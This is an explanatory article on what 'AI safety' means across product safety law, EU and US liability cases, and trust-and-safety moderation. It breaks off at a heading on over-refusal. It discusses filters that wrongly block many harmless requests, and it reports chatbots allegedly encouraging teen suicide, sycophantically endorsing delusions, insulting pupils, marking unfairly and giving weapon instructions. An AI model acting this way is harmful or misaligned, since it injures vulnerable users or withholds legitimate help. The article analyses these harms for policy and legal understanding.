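# Competing meanings of "AI safety", from product safety to existential risk

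## What "safe" means and who says it about AI

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. People use the phrase for at least four kinds of work. Product safety uses law and engineering to keep goods from injuring people or damaging property. Trust and safety, which began at online platforms, sets and enforces rules about content and conduct. Responsible AI, or AI ethics, deals with fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. Frontier safety aims to prevent catastrophes from the most capable AI models, whether people misuse the models or lose control of them.

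People in these fields disagree about which harms count and who may declare a system safe enough. A company can therefore call a model safe while its critics call it dangerous, and both can be right by their own definitions. Engineers developed a vocabulary for such arguments long before chatbots existed, and most of it applies to AI.

### Harm, hazard, risk and acceptable risk

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards. ISO and IEC, which are worldwide federations of national standards bodies, define harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words.

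IEC (2004) works through a small example in its introduction to the safety of electronic control systems. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, and a worker lifts the cover to clean the blade. The blade is the hazard. The risk depends on the harm it could do, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and on how often somebody lifts the cover, from less than once a month to many times a day. The engineers fit an interlock that cuts power to the motor and applies a brake once the cover rises 5 millimetres, so that the blade stops within a second. The interlock has to be more reliable if the possible injuries are worse or the cleaning is more frequent. In this case IEC chooses the second-lowest of four reliability levels.

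Safety engineers accept that some risk remains, since even a very good interlock will sometimes fail. ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Combined with their definition of harm, this makes safety freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes this as a dominant definition, especially in industry, though not the only one. IEC's 2004 introduction is narrower, because it treats damage to property or the environment as a safety matter only where it leads to people getting hurt.

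No measurement can show that a risk is acceptable. An engineer can estimate how often a safety interlock will fail, but somebody still has to decide whether that is too often. ISO and IEC tie the decision to "the current values of society", and they also allow for cost and for what is technically achievable. They want standards writers to revisit the acceptable level of risk when new technology makes further improvement affordable. A product can therefore stop being safe without changing, because people have come to expect better. The EU's AI Act also relies on a judgement. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, which covers risk management for "high-risk" AI systems, the risk left over after all precautions must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable". The provision doesn't specify who makes that judgement, but in practice it presumably falls first to the company that runs the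 risk assessment.

ISO and IEC are wary of the word "safe" because the public tends to hear it as a promise of protection from every hazard. They recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", for example. If people followed that advice, hardly anyone would speak of "AI safety", and they would name the
 danger instead.

In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) made the same point by asking "safe against what?" If a bridge collapses, people blame the engineers who designed it. But people also fall while climbing the arches, drop things on passing ships, commit crimes in the dark corners underneath and jump to their deaths. Most of this has not traditionally been the designer's responsibility. One can argue that it should be, because a designer can often fix problems that nobody can fix later. But no designer can foresee everything people will do with a bridge.

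Brigitte Nerlich's *AI safety* (2024), a post on the Making Science Public blog about the phrase and its spread, contrasts a language model with a parachute. Making a parachute safe means building it right for its one use, but a language model has a far wider range of uses. The same model can produce a kind letter to a sick relative or a blackmail plan.

### Who works on what

Product safety is the oldest of the four fields. Its engineers, manufacturers, insurers, standards committees and market regulators ask whether a product will hurt someone in normal or foreseeable use. They deal with AI as a part of cars and medical devices and, increasingly, as a product in its own right. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha calls the EU's AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart" in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*.

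Trust-and-safety staff decide what people may post and do online, and enforce those decisions. According to *What We Do*, from the field's professional body, TSPA, they work at large online services and small startups, and some are volunteers. They write policies, analyse threats and moderate content. For years they mostly took down posts after users flagged them. According to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), practitioners are now moving towards building protections into a system's design. Chatbots push them further in that direction because the company's own software produces the text.

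Responsible AI involves computer scientists, social scientists, lawyers and corporate governance staff, and much of their work takes place before release. A central concern is algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how an AI system treats or depicts groups of people. The 2026 paper on trust and safety defines responsible AI as work towards "safe, reliable, and ethical AI systems" and notes that many trust-and-safety jobs resemble responsible-AI jobs.

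Researchers at AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations work on frontier safety, as do staff at AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, covers the most capable general-purpose AI and the risks that arise from its most advanced abilities. Some of these risks have already led to documented harm. Others are uncertain but could be severe, and the worst are existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

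These meanings overlap. For example, the 2026 international report also covers invented facts and misleading medical advice, which a product engineer would recognise as ordinary defects. Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has gradually widened from its engineering core, a process that psychologists call concept creep.

### Five questions about a school chatbot

Imagine a company that sells schools a chatbot to tutor pupils and mark their essays. The chatbot encourages a distressed girl to hurt herself. It calls a boy stupid. It gives pupils who learned English as a second language lower marks than their classmates for equally good work. It also gives an older pupil with bad intentions usable instructions for a chemical weapon.

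The encouragement to self-harm would concern product regulators and also trust-and-safety teams, whose rules often cover the subject. The insult is also a matter for trust-and-safety teams. The marking would alarm people who work on responsible AI, and the weapon would alarm people who work on frontier safety. These groups would answer five questions differently: what the harm is, whom it affects, what evidence is needed, who decides, and what remedy follows.

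Self-harm is an injury, and a chemical weapon can injure a great many people, so both fit the engineers' definition of harm. The insult probably does not. Fearnley and Habli explain that safety engineers traditionally counted psychological damage only when it was severe, such as trauma. The unfair marks do not damage anyone's health, property or environment. A chatbot that discriminates against some of its pupils can therefore be safe by the engineering definition, though it may well be unlawful.

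The victims differ as well. In the first two cases the victim is the child using the chatbot. ISO and IEC call such a child a vulnerable consumer, meaning someone at greater risk because of, for example, age or limited literacy. The biased marking harms a group of pupils, and individual pupils may never notice it. In the weapon case, the danger comes from the user, and the likely victims have never used the chatbot.

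The evidence differs for each harm. A single transcript proves the insult, but proving the bias requires comparing the marks on many essays with those given by human examiners who didn't know who wrote them, because each low mark may look reasonable by itself. For self-harm, governments often respond to a few terrible cases. *DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools* (Education Business, 2026) reported that Britain's education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, cited "high profile cases" that suggested a link between conversational AI and self-harm when she announced tougher expectations for AI in schools in January 2026.

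Nobody wants to wait for such a case with the weapon. The usual way of estimating risk, multiplying probability by severity, gives little help here. An insult of severity 1 that occurs in one conversation in a thousand scores 0.001. A catastrophe a million times as severe that occurs in one conversation in a billion also scores 0.001. A tester can count how often insults occur, but the one-in-a-billion figure is a guess, and if the true rate is a hundred times higher, the risk is too.

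Hansson imagines an analysis showing that a new ship is almost unsinkable and that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. The same argument supports precautions against the weapon, though it does not settle how many to take or how much to spend on them. The 2026 international report found substantial uncertainty about how far AI raises the real-world danger from weapons generally, given the practical barriers to building one, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The report calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed.

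For schools in England, the Department for Education sets out what counts as safe AI. It first published product safety standards for generative AI in January 2025 and expanded them a year later. *Generative AI* (2025) says that a product should detect signs of distress, direct the pupil to human help and alert the school's safeguarding lead where necessary. It should also block "harmful or inappropriate content" and withstand attempts to trick it into providing such content. The Department's idea of safety extends to how a product teaches and presents itself. A tutoring product should not give a full solution before the pupil has made a genuine attempt, and outside short role-play exercises it should avoid phrases such as "I think", which might make it seem like a person.

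The Department is much less specific about fairness. It points suppliers to the Equality Act and data protection guidance and asks them to test with a diverse range of users, but it sets no test that compares the marks of different groups. It has no section on weapons, although its general rule on harmful content could cover them. The Department has decided in detail how a product should respond to a lonely or distressed child, but it leaves suppliers to decide much of what counts as "inappropriate". Whether a product gives out dangerous chemistry information depends largely on whoever built the underlying model.

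These harms also need different remedies. ISO and IEC recommend designing the hazard out if possible, then adding guards, and only then relying on instructions to the user, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. A filter on the chatbot's answers is a guard that might catch the insult and the encouragement to self-harm, but it wouldn't catch the faulty marking, because a mark of 54 contains nothing objectionable. The company would have to correct the marking system and have people re-mark the essays. For the weapon, the most reliable remedy may be for the model's developer to try to keep the relevant knowledge out of the model, or to decline to release the model.

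A safety measure can also create new problems. A filter that blocks every mention of suicide, for example, would block a lesson on *Romeo and Juliet*. ISO and IEC warn standards writers that a measure against one risk can create another that is also intolerable.

Suppose the company fixes the chatbot so that it is polite, sends distressed pupils to a counsellor and refuses to help with weapons, but it still marks second-language pupils down. The company could truthfully advertise three successful safety tests, but the parents of the second-language pupils would have good reason to feel misled.

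### How the phrase spread

In the early 2010s, only a small circle of researchers used the term "AI safety". One of them, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, spoke of "AI safety engineering" at an academic conference in 2011. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for AI safety research, signed by prominent AI scientists and Elon Musk. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Nerlich searched the Nexis news database and found that English-language coverage of "AI safety" rose sharply soon afterwards. In November 2023 the British government hosted an international "AI Safety Summit".

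## Product safety law: protecting people from defective products

Product safety law is much older than AI, and it applies to AI because companies now build AI into products or sell it as a product. Manufacturers have to find and reduce hazards before a sale. Afterwards they have to report accidents, recall dangerous goods and compensate people their products have injured. European law emphasizes checks before sale. American regulators approve some goods in advance, such as many medical devices, but the United States relies on recalls and lawsuits for most consumer products.

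### Checks before sale and recalls afterwards

A manufacturer begins with a hazard analysis, as in IEC's example of the blade under a hinged cover. Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required one for consumer products that have no more specific safety rules. Under the Regulation, a product is safe if normal or reasonably foreseeable use poses no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use. A chair manufacturer, for example, has to plan for people standing on its chairs. Manufacturers also have to consider whether a product can learn and change after sale. But the Regulation defines a product as an "item" and does not mention software sold on its own, so whether it covers a chatbot is debatable.

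Standards turn a general demand for safety into something an engineer can measure, such as how far a cover may rise before the motor loses power. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the rules that the standard covers. Many products, including toys and medical devices, also need a conformity assessment, a check of the product against the rules. The manufacturer often does this itself and signs a declaration. For a pacemaker, it must bring in an independent organisation, known in EU law as a notified body.

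This approach works less well for chatbots. A laboratory can lift a machine's cover a thousand times and measure how long the blade takes to stop, but no test of how a chatbot responds to a lonely teenager is as authoritative.

Once a product is on sale, the manufacturer has to tell the authorities about dangers it discovers. In the United States, a company generally has 24 hours to inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission after it obtains information pointing to a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A recall may follow, though software can be fixed without anyone returning the product. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its Autopilot driver-assistance system and sent the repair as a download. A chatbot company can likewise change its product for every user overnight. Repairs are therefore quick, but by the time a lawsuit begins,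 outsiders may no longer have access to the version that caused the harm.

### High-risk AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, builds on this system. Many of its requirements apply only to "high-risk" AI, and a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Suppose the engineers in IEC's example replace the interlock with a camera and a neural network that stops the blade when it detects a hand. The network is now a "safety component", because it performs a safety function and a failure could injure someone, whereas a network that only counts the slices would not be one. An AI safety component is high-risk if one of the product laws listed in the Act covers the product and requires an outside assessment of it. The same goes for AI that is itself such a product, like some software that reads medical scans.

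A system can also be high-risk because of its use. The Act lists eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A system that marks pupils' essays is covered, so its provider has to manage risks, check the training data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. For most of the listed uses, the provider may assess its own compliance. If a serious incident happens, the provider generally has 15 days to report it, or 10 if somebody has died.

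Companies do not have to meet these high-risk requirements yet. The rules for the listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that July. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the amendment gives providers until 2 December 2027 and leaves the obligations unchanged. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system still took effect on 2 August 2026.

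The AI Act names health, safety and fundamental rights separately as things to protect. Biased essay marking threatens a fundamental right, so the EU can regulate it without calling it unsafe. This distinction is clearer than most public debate about AI safety, but it produces some odd results. A chatbot sold purely as a companion for lonely teenagers is not on the high-risk list. Its provider must disclose that it is AI and must not use seriously harmful manipulation, but has few of the duties that apply to essay marking, even though the companion seems more likely to cause a child's death. The Act's rules on systemic risk, which cover the most capable general-purpose models, belong to frontier safety.

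### Compensation under the new EU directive

Since 1985, European law has let people claim compensation for injuries from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that puts its own brand on another firm's AI counts as a manufacturer and cannot use its terms of service to escape liability to an injured person.

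If a tutoring chatbot in an EU country encourages a pupil to hurt herself and she does, her family has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Damage to psychological health counts if it is "medically recognised", which would include diagnosed depression but not hurt feelings. According to Fearnley and Habli, safety engineers traditionally drew a similar line.

The chatbot is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". A court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning, and the needs of the intended users. People can presumably expect more safety from a children's tutor than from a programming tool.

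The family probably can't explain why a neural network produced a particular sentence, and in many cases neither can the company. But if the family presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the chatbot didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help a family win compensation. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

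A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence for software still under its control, so it remains liable for a bad update or for failing to supply a necessary safety update. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and AI companies will probably do so. Courts will then have to decide whether a company that knows its model fails in unpredictable ways can claim that it could not have discovered one particular failure.

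The Directive does not cover many of the losses that people blame on AI. Its list of compensable damage does not include an unfair mark, and it covers lost money only when the loss results from listed damage, such as an injury. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility between the many companies behind one AI system. Members of the European Parliament are split over reviving the rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one Green member as saying that "if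 a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

The Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text set the start a day later, but the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected it. Older products stay under the old rules, so lawyers will presumably argue about when an updated chatbot counts as a new product.

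Each member state also has to write the Directive into national law, and at least one is late. In Austria, consultation on a draft law ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had still not put a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. People cannot normally rely on a directive against a private company until their country has passed a law implementing it, so Austrians may have to use the older, weaker rules for a while.

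### The American cost-benefit test

American product liability law comes mostly from state courts, and the details vary by state. A single badly assembled kettle has a manufacturing defect. The chatbot suits mainly allege failure to warn and design defects, which affect every copy of a product.

One test for a design defect is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents who brought *Raine v. OpenAI* argue that ChatGPT failed this test, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. The test works well for an exploding bottle but less well for complicated technology, since ordinary consumers may not know how safe that technology could be. Many courts therefore weigh the danger of a design against the cost of a safer one. California courts use both tests.

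Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, each has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious injury, and the court values each injury at $5 million. The company should expect 10 injuries and $50 million in harm. If a $20 million redesign would prevent all of them, the existing design fails the test because the redesign would cost less than the harm it prevents.

Small changes in these assumptions can reverse the result. The redesign has to prevent at least four of the ten injuries to break even. If it prevents only three, it saves $15 million, less than it costs. If new filters refuse so many harmless questions that the chatbot is worth $4 less to each user, users lose $40 million. That raises the full cost of the redesign to $60 million, more than the $50 million of harm. And if the true injury rate is three in ten million, the expected loss is only $15 million, also less than the redesign costs.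 Both sides will want the company's conversation logs, because nobody can estimate the injury rate well without them.

A warning costs far less than a redesign, so cost is usually a reason to give one. The harder question in failure-to-warn cases is whether anyone would have acted on the warning. A teenager may click through a notice that might lead a parent to delete the app.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

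Character A.I. is an app where people talk to chatbots, many modelled on fictional characters or celebrities. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023. After he died, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. Sewell talked mostly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some conversations were romantic or sexual. The Characters imitated human habits such as stuttering and typing pauses, and many claimed to be real people. He became withdrawn and quit the school basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and wrote to one Character about coming home to her, and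 the Character urged him to do so. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' request to dismiss the case. At that stage, an American judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app had caused the boy's death.

Character Technologies argued that it provided a service and that product liability did not apply. Florida law has no definition of "product" that settles the point. American courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, for instance when families blamed violent video games for killings. But in 2022 a Florida court treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product after it allegedly distracted a driver, who then hit someone. That complaint was about how the app worked. Conway likewise separated the app's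 workings from the ideas it expressed, holding that Character A.I. was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about several design choices, including the lack of age checks, the human mannerisms and the absence of any way to block indecent content.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case, because users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they were. She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human being still makes an expressive choice after handing a decision to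 a language model.

Most of the claims survived, including failure to warn. For that claim, it was enough at this stage for Garcia to say that she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known the danger. Google also remained a defendant, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product.

The ruling worried defenders of free speech. The civil-liberties group FIRE complains in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that Conway gave the First Amendment "only a cursory analysis". The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the decision to encourage more lawsuits. He thought it might give plaintiffs false hope, or that such suits might eventually destroy the AI industry. FIRE has a point, since a chatbot's words look much more like speech than a ride-hailing app does. But the defendants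 had asked Conway to dismiss every claim before anyone had examined the evidence, and a missing age check is hard to describe as speech.

No jury heard the case, because Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed it and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agreement in principle covered several families' suits. The 2025 ruling gave later plaintiffs a model for their complaints, but it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge and does not bind other courts. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* therefore seems to overstate its importance in calling it "a complete game-changer".

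### Lawsuits and statutes since then

OpenAI now faces the largest group of cases. On 3 February, a San Francisco judge ordered suits from around the state to be coordinated in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order covered twelve suits, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and they blame a "sycophantic design", meaning one that tends to agree with the user. The amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges defective design and failure to warn under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. It also makes both claims in negligence, so the parents can still try to prove carelessness if the strict liability claims fail.

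More suits followed in the autumn. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three on 16 October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. In the other two, adults allege that the chatbot caused their psychosis. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by parents who allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medication.

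Another suit, like the school chatbot example in the previous section, concerns a student's use of a chatbot. In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), lawyers for a 13-year-old girl allege that Google's Gemini, which she used on a school laptop, helped her plan her suicide and hide her distress. They say Gemini never alerted her parents or the school. England's Department for Education expects chatbots in schools to raise such an alert.

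The companies dispute that product liability fits. In a different suicide case, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for such claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). When the user has injured somebody else, companies also argue that they could not have foreseen it, as OpenAI does about a mass shooting at Florida State University (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit to continue over a man who killed his mother and himself, but the dispute was about parallel proceedings in state court (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026), so the ruling is little guide to whether ChatGPT was defective.

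The closest thing to a jury test was a social media case. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed a young user, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A judge has since refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, as Law360 reports in *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The jurors evidently accepted that a company can be careless in designing software. But the case concerned platforms that mostly carry other people's posts, whereas a chatbot company's own model writes the text.

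Some states have passed laws for companion chatbots, and legislators of both parties find child safety easy to support. California's law took effect in January 2026. An operator must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and must remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York requires a similar procedure and reminders but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Such laws spare a court much of the argument about what counts as a defect, because the court can check whether an operator has the required procedure, but they do less to establish whether the procedure works.

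Congress could settle whether AI is a product by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law. If Congress does not pass it before the new session in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The White House has instead proposed a framework for a single national standard under which states should not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. The EU chose nearly the opposite rule in its Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer whose defective product contributed to an injury cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming somebody else's misconduct.

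### Where the defect is

An expert can look for a kettle's fault by examining another one from the same production line. But two people who type the same words into a chatbot may get different answers, and after months of conversation no two users have quite the same chatbot. A plaintiff who points to one terrible sentence has shown that the system can produce it, but not yet that a better design would have avoided it.

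Comparing failure rates could help a court decide whether a chatbot's design is defective. Suppose an expert runs the old design and a safer one through the same 10,000 simulated conversations with distressed teenagers. The old design encourages self-harm in 40 of them, and the safer one in 10. The court can treat the 30 additional failures as the defect and weigh them against the cost of the redesign. The same figures help show causation, because the safer design would have avoided at least three-quarters of the old design's failures, which exceeds the "more likely than not" standard that American civil courts usually require. Both uses depend on whether the simulated teenagers behave like real ones, and the two sides' experts would surely disagree about that.

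Failure rates do not solve the free-speech problem, because somebody still has to decide which answers count as failures. Courts have faced a similar problem with books. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court held that the book's contents were not a product, but distinguished them from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. ChatGPT can produce a schedule for reducing epilepsy medication, which looks a lot like a chart, as well as a conversation about whether life is worth living, which looks more like a book. A court may therefore have to treat ChatGPT as a product for some purposes and not for others.

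Conway's distinction between design and expression also gets harder to apply the more a complaint depends on what the product says. Age checks and time limits are clearly design. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user comes from how the company trained it, but the chatbot expresses that agreement in words. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* warns that if plaintiffs can call every choice about presenting speech "design", they can get around the First Amendment.

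One way to limit this danger is to ask whether the company could fix the alleged defect without suppressing an idea. The complaint in the Habib case is partly about gloomy philosophy, which a 15-year-old could also find by borrowing Schopenhauer from a library. But a book does not adapt its argument to the reader or keep a conversation going for three months. A company could change how a chatbot does both without restricting the philosophy it discusses.

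## Trust and safety: rules for what a model may say

American judges hesitate to treat a chatbot's words as a defective product. Trust-and-safety teams deal with those words directly, by writing rules about what a chatbot may say and building or buying the software that enforces them. Most of their methods, and the name of their field, come from online marketplaces and social media.

### From eBay to chatbots

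The term "trust and safety" emerged between 1999 and 2010, according to TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*. The auction site eBay adopted it early. Its buyers had to pay strangers for goods they had never seen, so they needed to trust both the sellers and eBay. "Safety" meant keeping users safe on the site. In 1999 eBay advertised a trust and safety programme that included escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive.

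eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, wanted users to police one another. Meg Whitman, who ran the company as it became a multinational, wanted a "well-lit marketplace" with central rules. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, argues that trust and safety reconciled these two visions by presenting corporate control as protection for users. Other large platforms then adopted the model.

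American law made moderation less risky for online services. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it filtered and edited what users wrote, so a company that moderated nothing would have been safer in court. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which shields online services from liability for most of what their users post and leaves them free to moderate it.

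Almost no technology company had a dedicated moderation team before the early 2000s, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. Early moderation mostly targeted spam and fraud. Social media gave moderators much harder questions, since removing a politician's post attracts far more public attention than deleting an advertisement for fake watches. Platforms also began to use milder measures, such as warnings, labels and reduced visibility. Citron and Waldman (2026) recount in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that by the mid-2010s the biggest companies had hundreds of trust-and-safety employees and thousands of contractors. They add that companies have recently fired many of these people, and that the remaining work is turning into legal compliance.

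Software now often acts before any user complains. eBay's *Global Transparency Report 2025* (2026) states that the company blocked 98.2% of prohibited listings as sellers created them. That figure presumably excludes prohibited listings that eBay never found, and it does not measure how many legitimate sellers the software turned away.

Chatbot companies took over this habit of checking text before anyone sees it, although a chatbot's answer usually has only a single reader.

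### Safety as a rate

Researchers at Google gave this kind of safety a definition in 2023. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, define safety as "reducing potentially harmful outputs". They measure it with a "safe rate":

safe rate = 1 − (harmful outputs ÷ all outputs)

If a model produces 150 harmful outputs in response to 10,000 prompts, its safe rate is 98.5%. The company then sets a minimum safe rate, overall and for each kind of harm. Hao and colleagues counted the sexually explicit, gory and hateful pictures that an image generator produced, whether they came from innocent prompts or from users who had tried to obtain them.

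This differs a good deal from the engineers' definition of safety. The safe rate counts outputs, whether or not they hurt anyone, and does not reflect severity unless the company sets a stricter minimum for the worse harms.

The rate also depends on the prompts. About half of the 10,226 prompts in the Google experiment were attempts to provoke something harmful, and models normally do worse on those than on everyday requests. A safe rate of 98.5% therefore means little without knowing what the testers asked. A chatbot that refused every request would also get a perfect score.

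### How a rule becomes a refusal

Suppose a company wants its chatbot not to help with violent crime. It starts with a written policy. A ban on "violence" would be too broad, because it would cover war reporting and most detective novels. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) provides a better model, a policy written for a safety benchmark. Under this policy, an answer may describe a violent crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" one. Fiction is an exception, so a bank robber in a story may urge on his accomplice, but the chatbot still may not encourage the user to commit a violent crime.

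People then apply the policy to examples. For AILuminate, three raters labelled each sampled answer as violating or not violating, and the majority decided. They had instructions to set aside their personal views and to assume benign intent when a case was truly ambiguous. Raters still disagree, often because the policy is unclear, so a company may have to rewrite the policy and label the examples again.

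Next, engineers use the labelled examples to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. The classifier scores each new text. It might give 0.10 to a question about why medieval towns hanged thieves, 0.55 to a request for a realistic stabbing scene, and 0.97 to a request for help stabbing a neighbour.

Someone has to choose the threshold at which the company acts. At 0.90 the filter stops only the last of these requests, while at 0.50 it also stops the novelist's. Ghosh and colleagues tuned their classifiers to miss as few violations as possible, so the classifiers wrongly flag many acceptable answers. These errors matter less in a benchmark, where they also affect the reference system used for comparison, than in a live product, where they annoy many users.

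The company can run such a classifier on the user's request, on the model's answer, or on both. Hao and colleagues explain that an input filter stops a harmful request before it reaches the model, and an output filter hides a harmful result from the user. Besides blocking, the company could show a scripted refusal, or let the answer through with a warning or a helpline number. It could also set a lower threshold for warning than for blocking.

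Developers also train the same policy into the model. In one common method, people or another AI model compare pairs of answers and choose the one that follows the policy better. The developer then adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. A model trained this way declines in its own words, without a separate filter. Developers can also remove material from the training data so the model never learns it. A filter is much quicker to change than a model, which makes it attractive to a company that has just had bad press.

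### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Suppose a filter catches 95% of the requests that break the rules and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Suppose also that users send a million requests, and 0.5% of them break the rules.

| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rules | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Harmless | 995,000 | 19,900 | 975,100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 24,650 | 975,350 |

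The filter blocks 24,650 requests, and 19,900 of them, or about 81%, are harmless. Harmless requests are so much more common that the 2% the filter wrongly blocks outnumber the 95% of harmful requests it catches.

A laboratory test can hide this. If half of the million test requests break the rules, the same filter blocks 475,000 bad requests and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of what it blocks is harmless. To bring the harmless share of blocked requests down to half among real users, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to below 0.5% while still catching as many violations.

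Another remedy is a second, more careful check of whatever the first filter flags. If this check releases 90% of the harmless requests and mistakenly releases 5% of the bad ones, about 2,000 harmless and 4,500 bad requests stay blocked. The harmless share of blocked requests falls to roughly 31%. Because the second check handles only about 2.5% of the traffic, it can be slow and expensive.

Whether 19,900 mistakes are too many depends on the rule. Many people would accept them from a filter that screens for nerve agent instructions, but hardly anyone would accept them from one that screens for swearing. The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Someone who asks for recipes may never trigger the filter, while a toxicologist or a crime novelist may trigger it every day.

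### Measuring over-refusal

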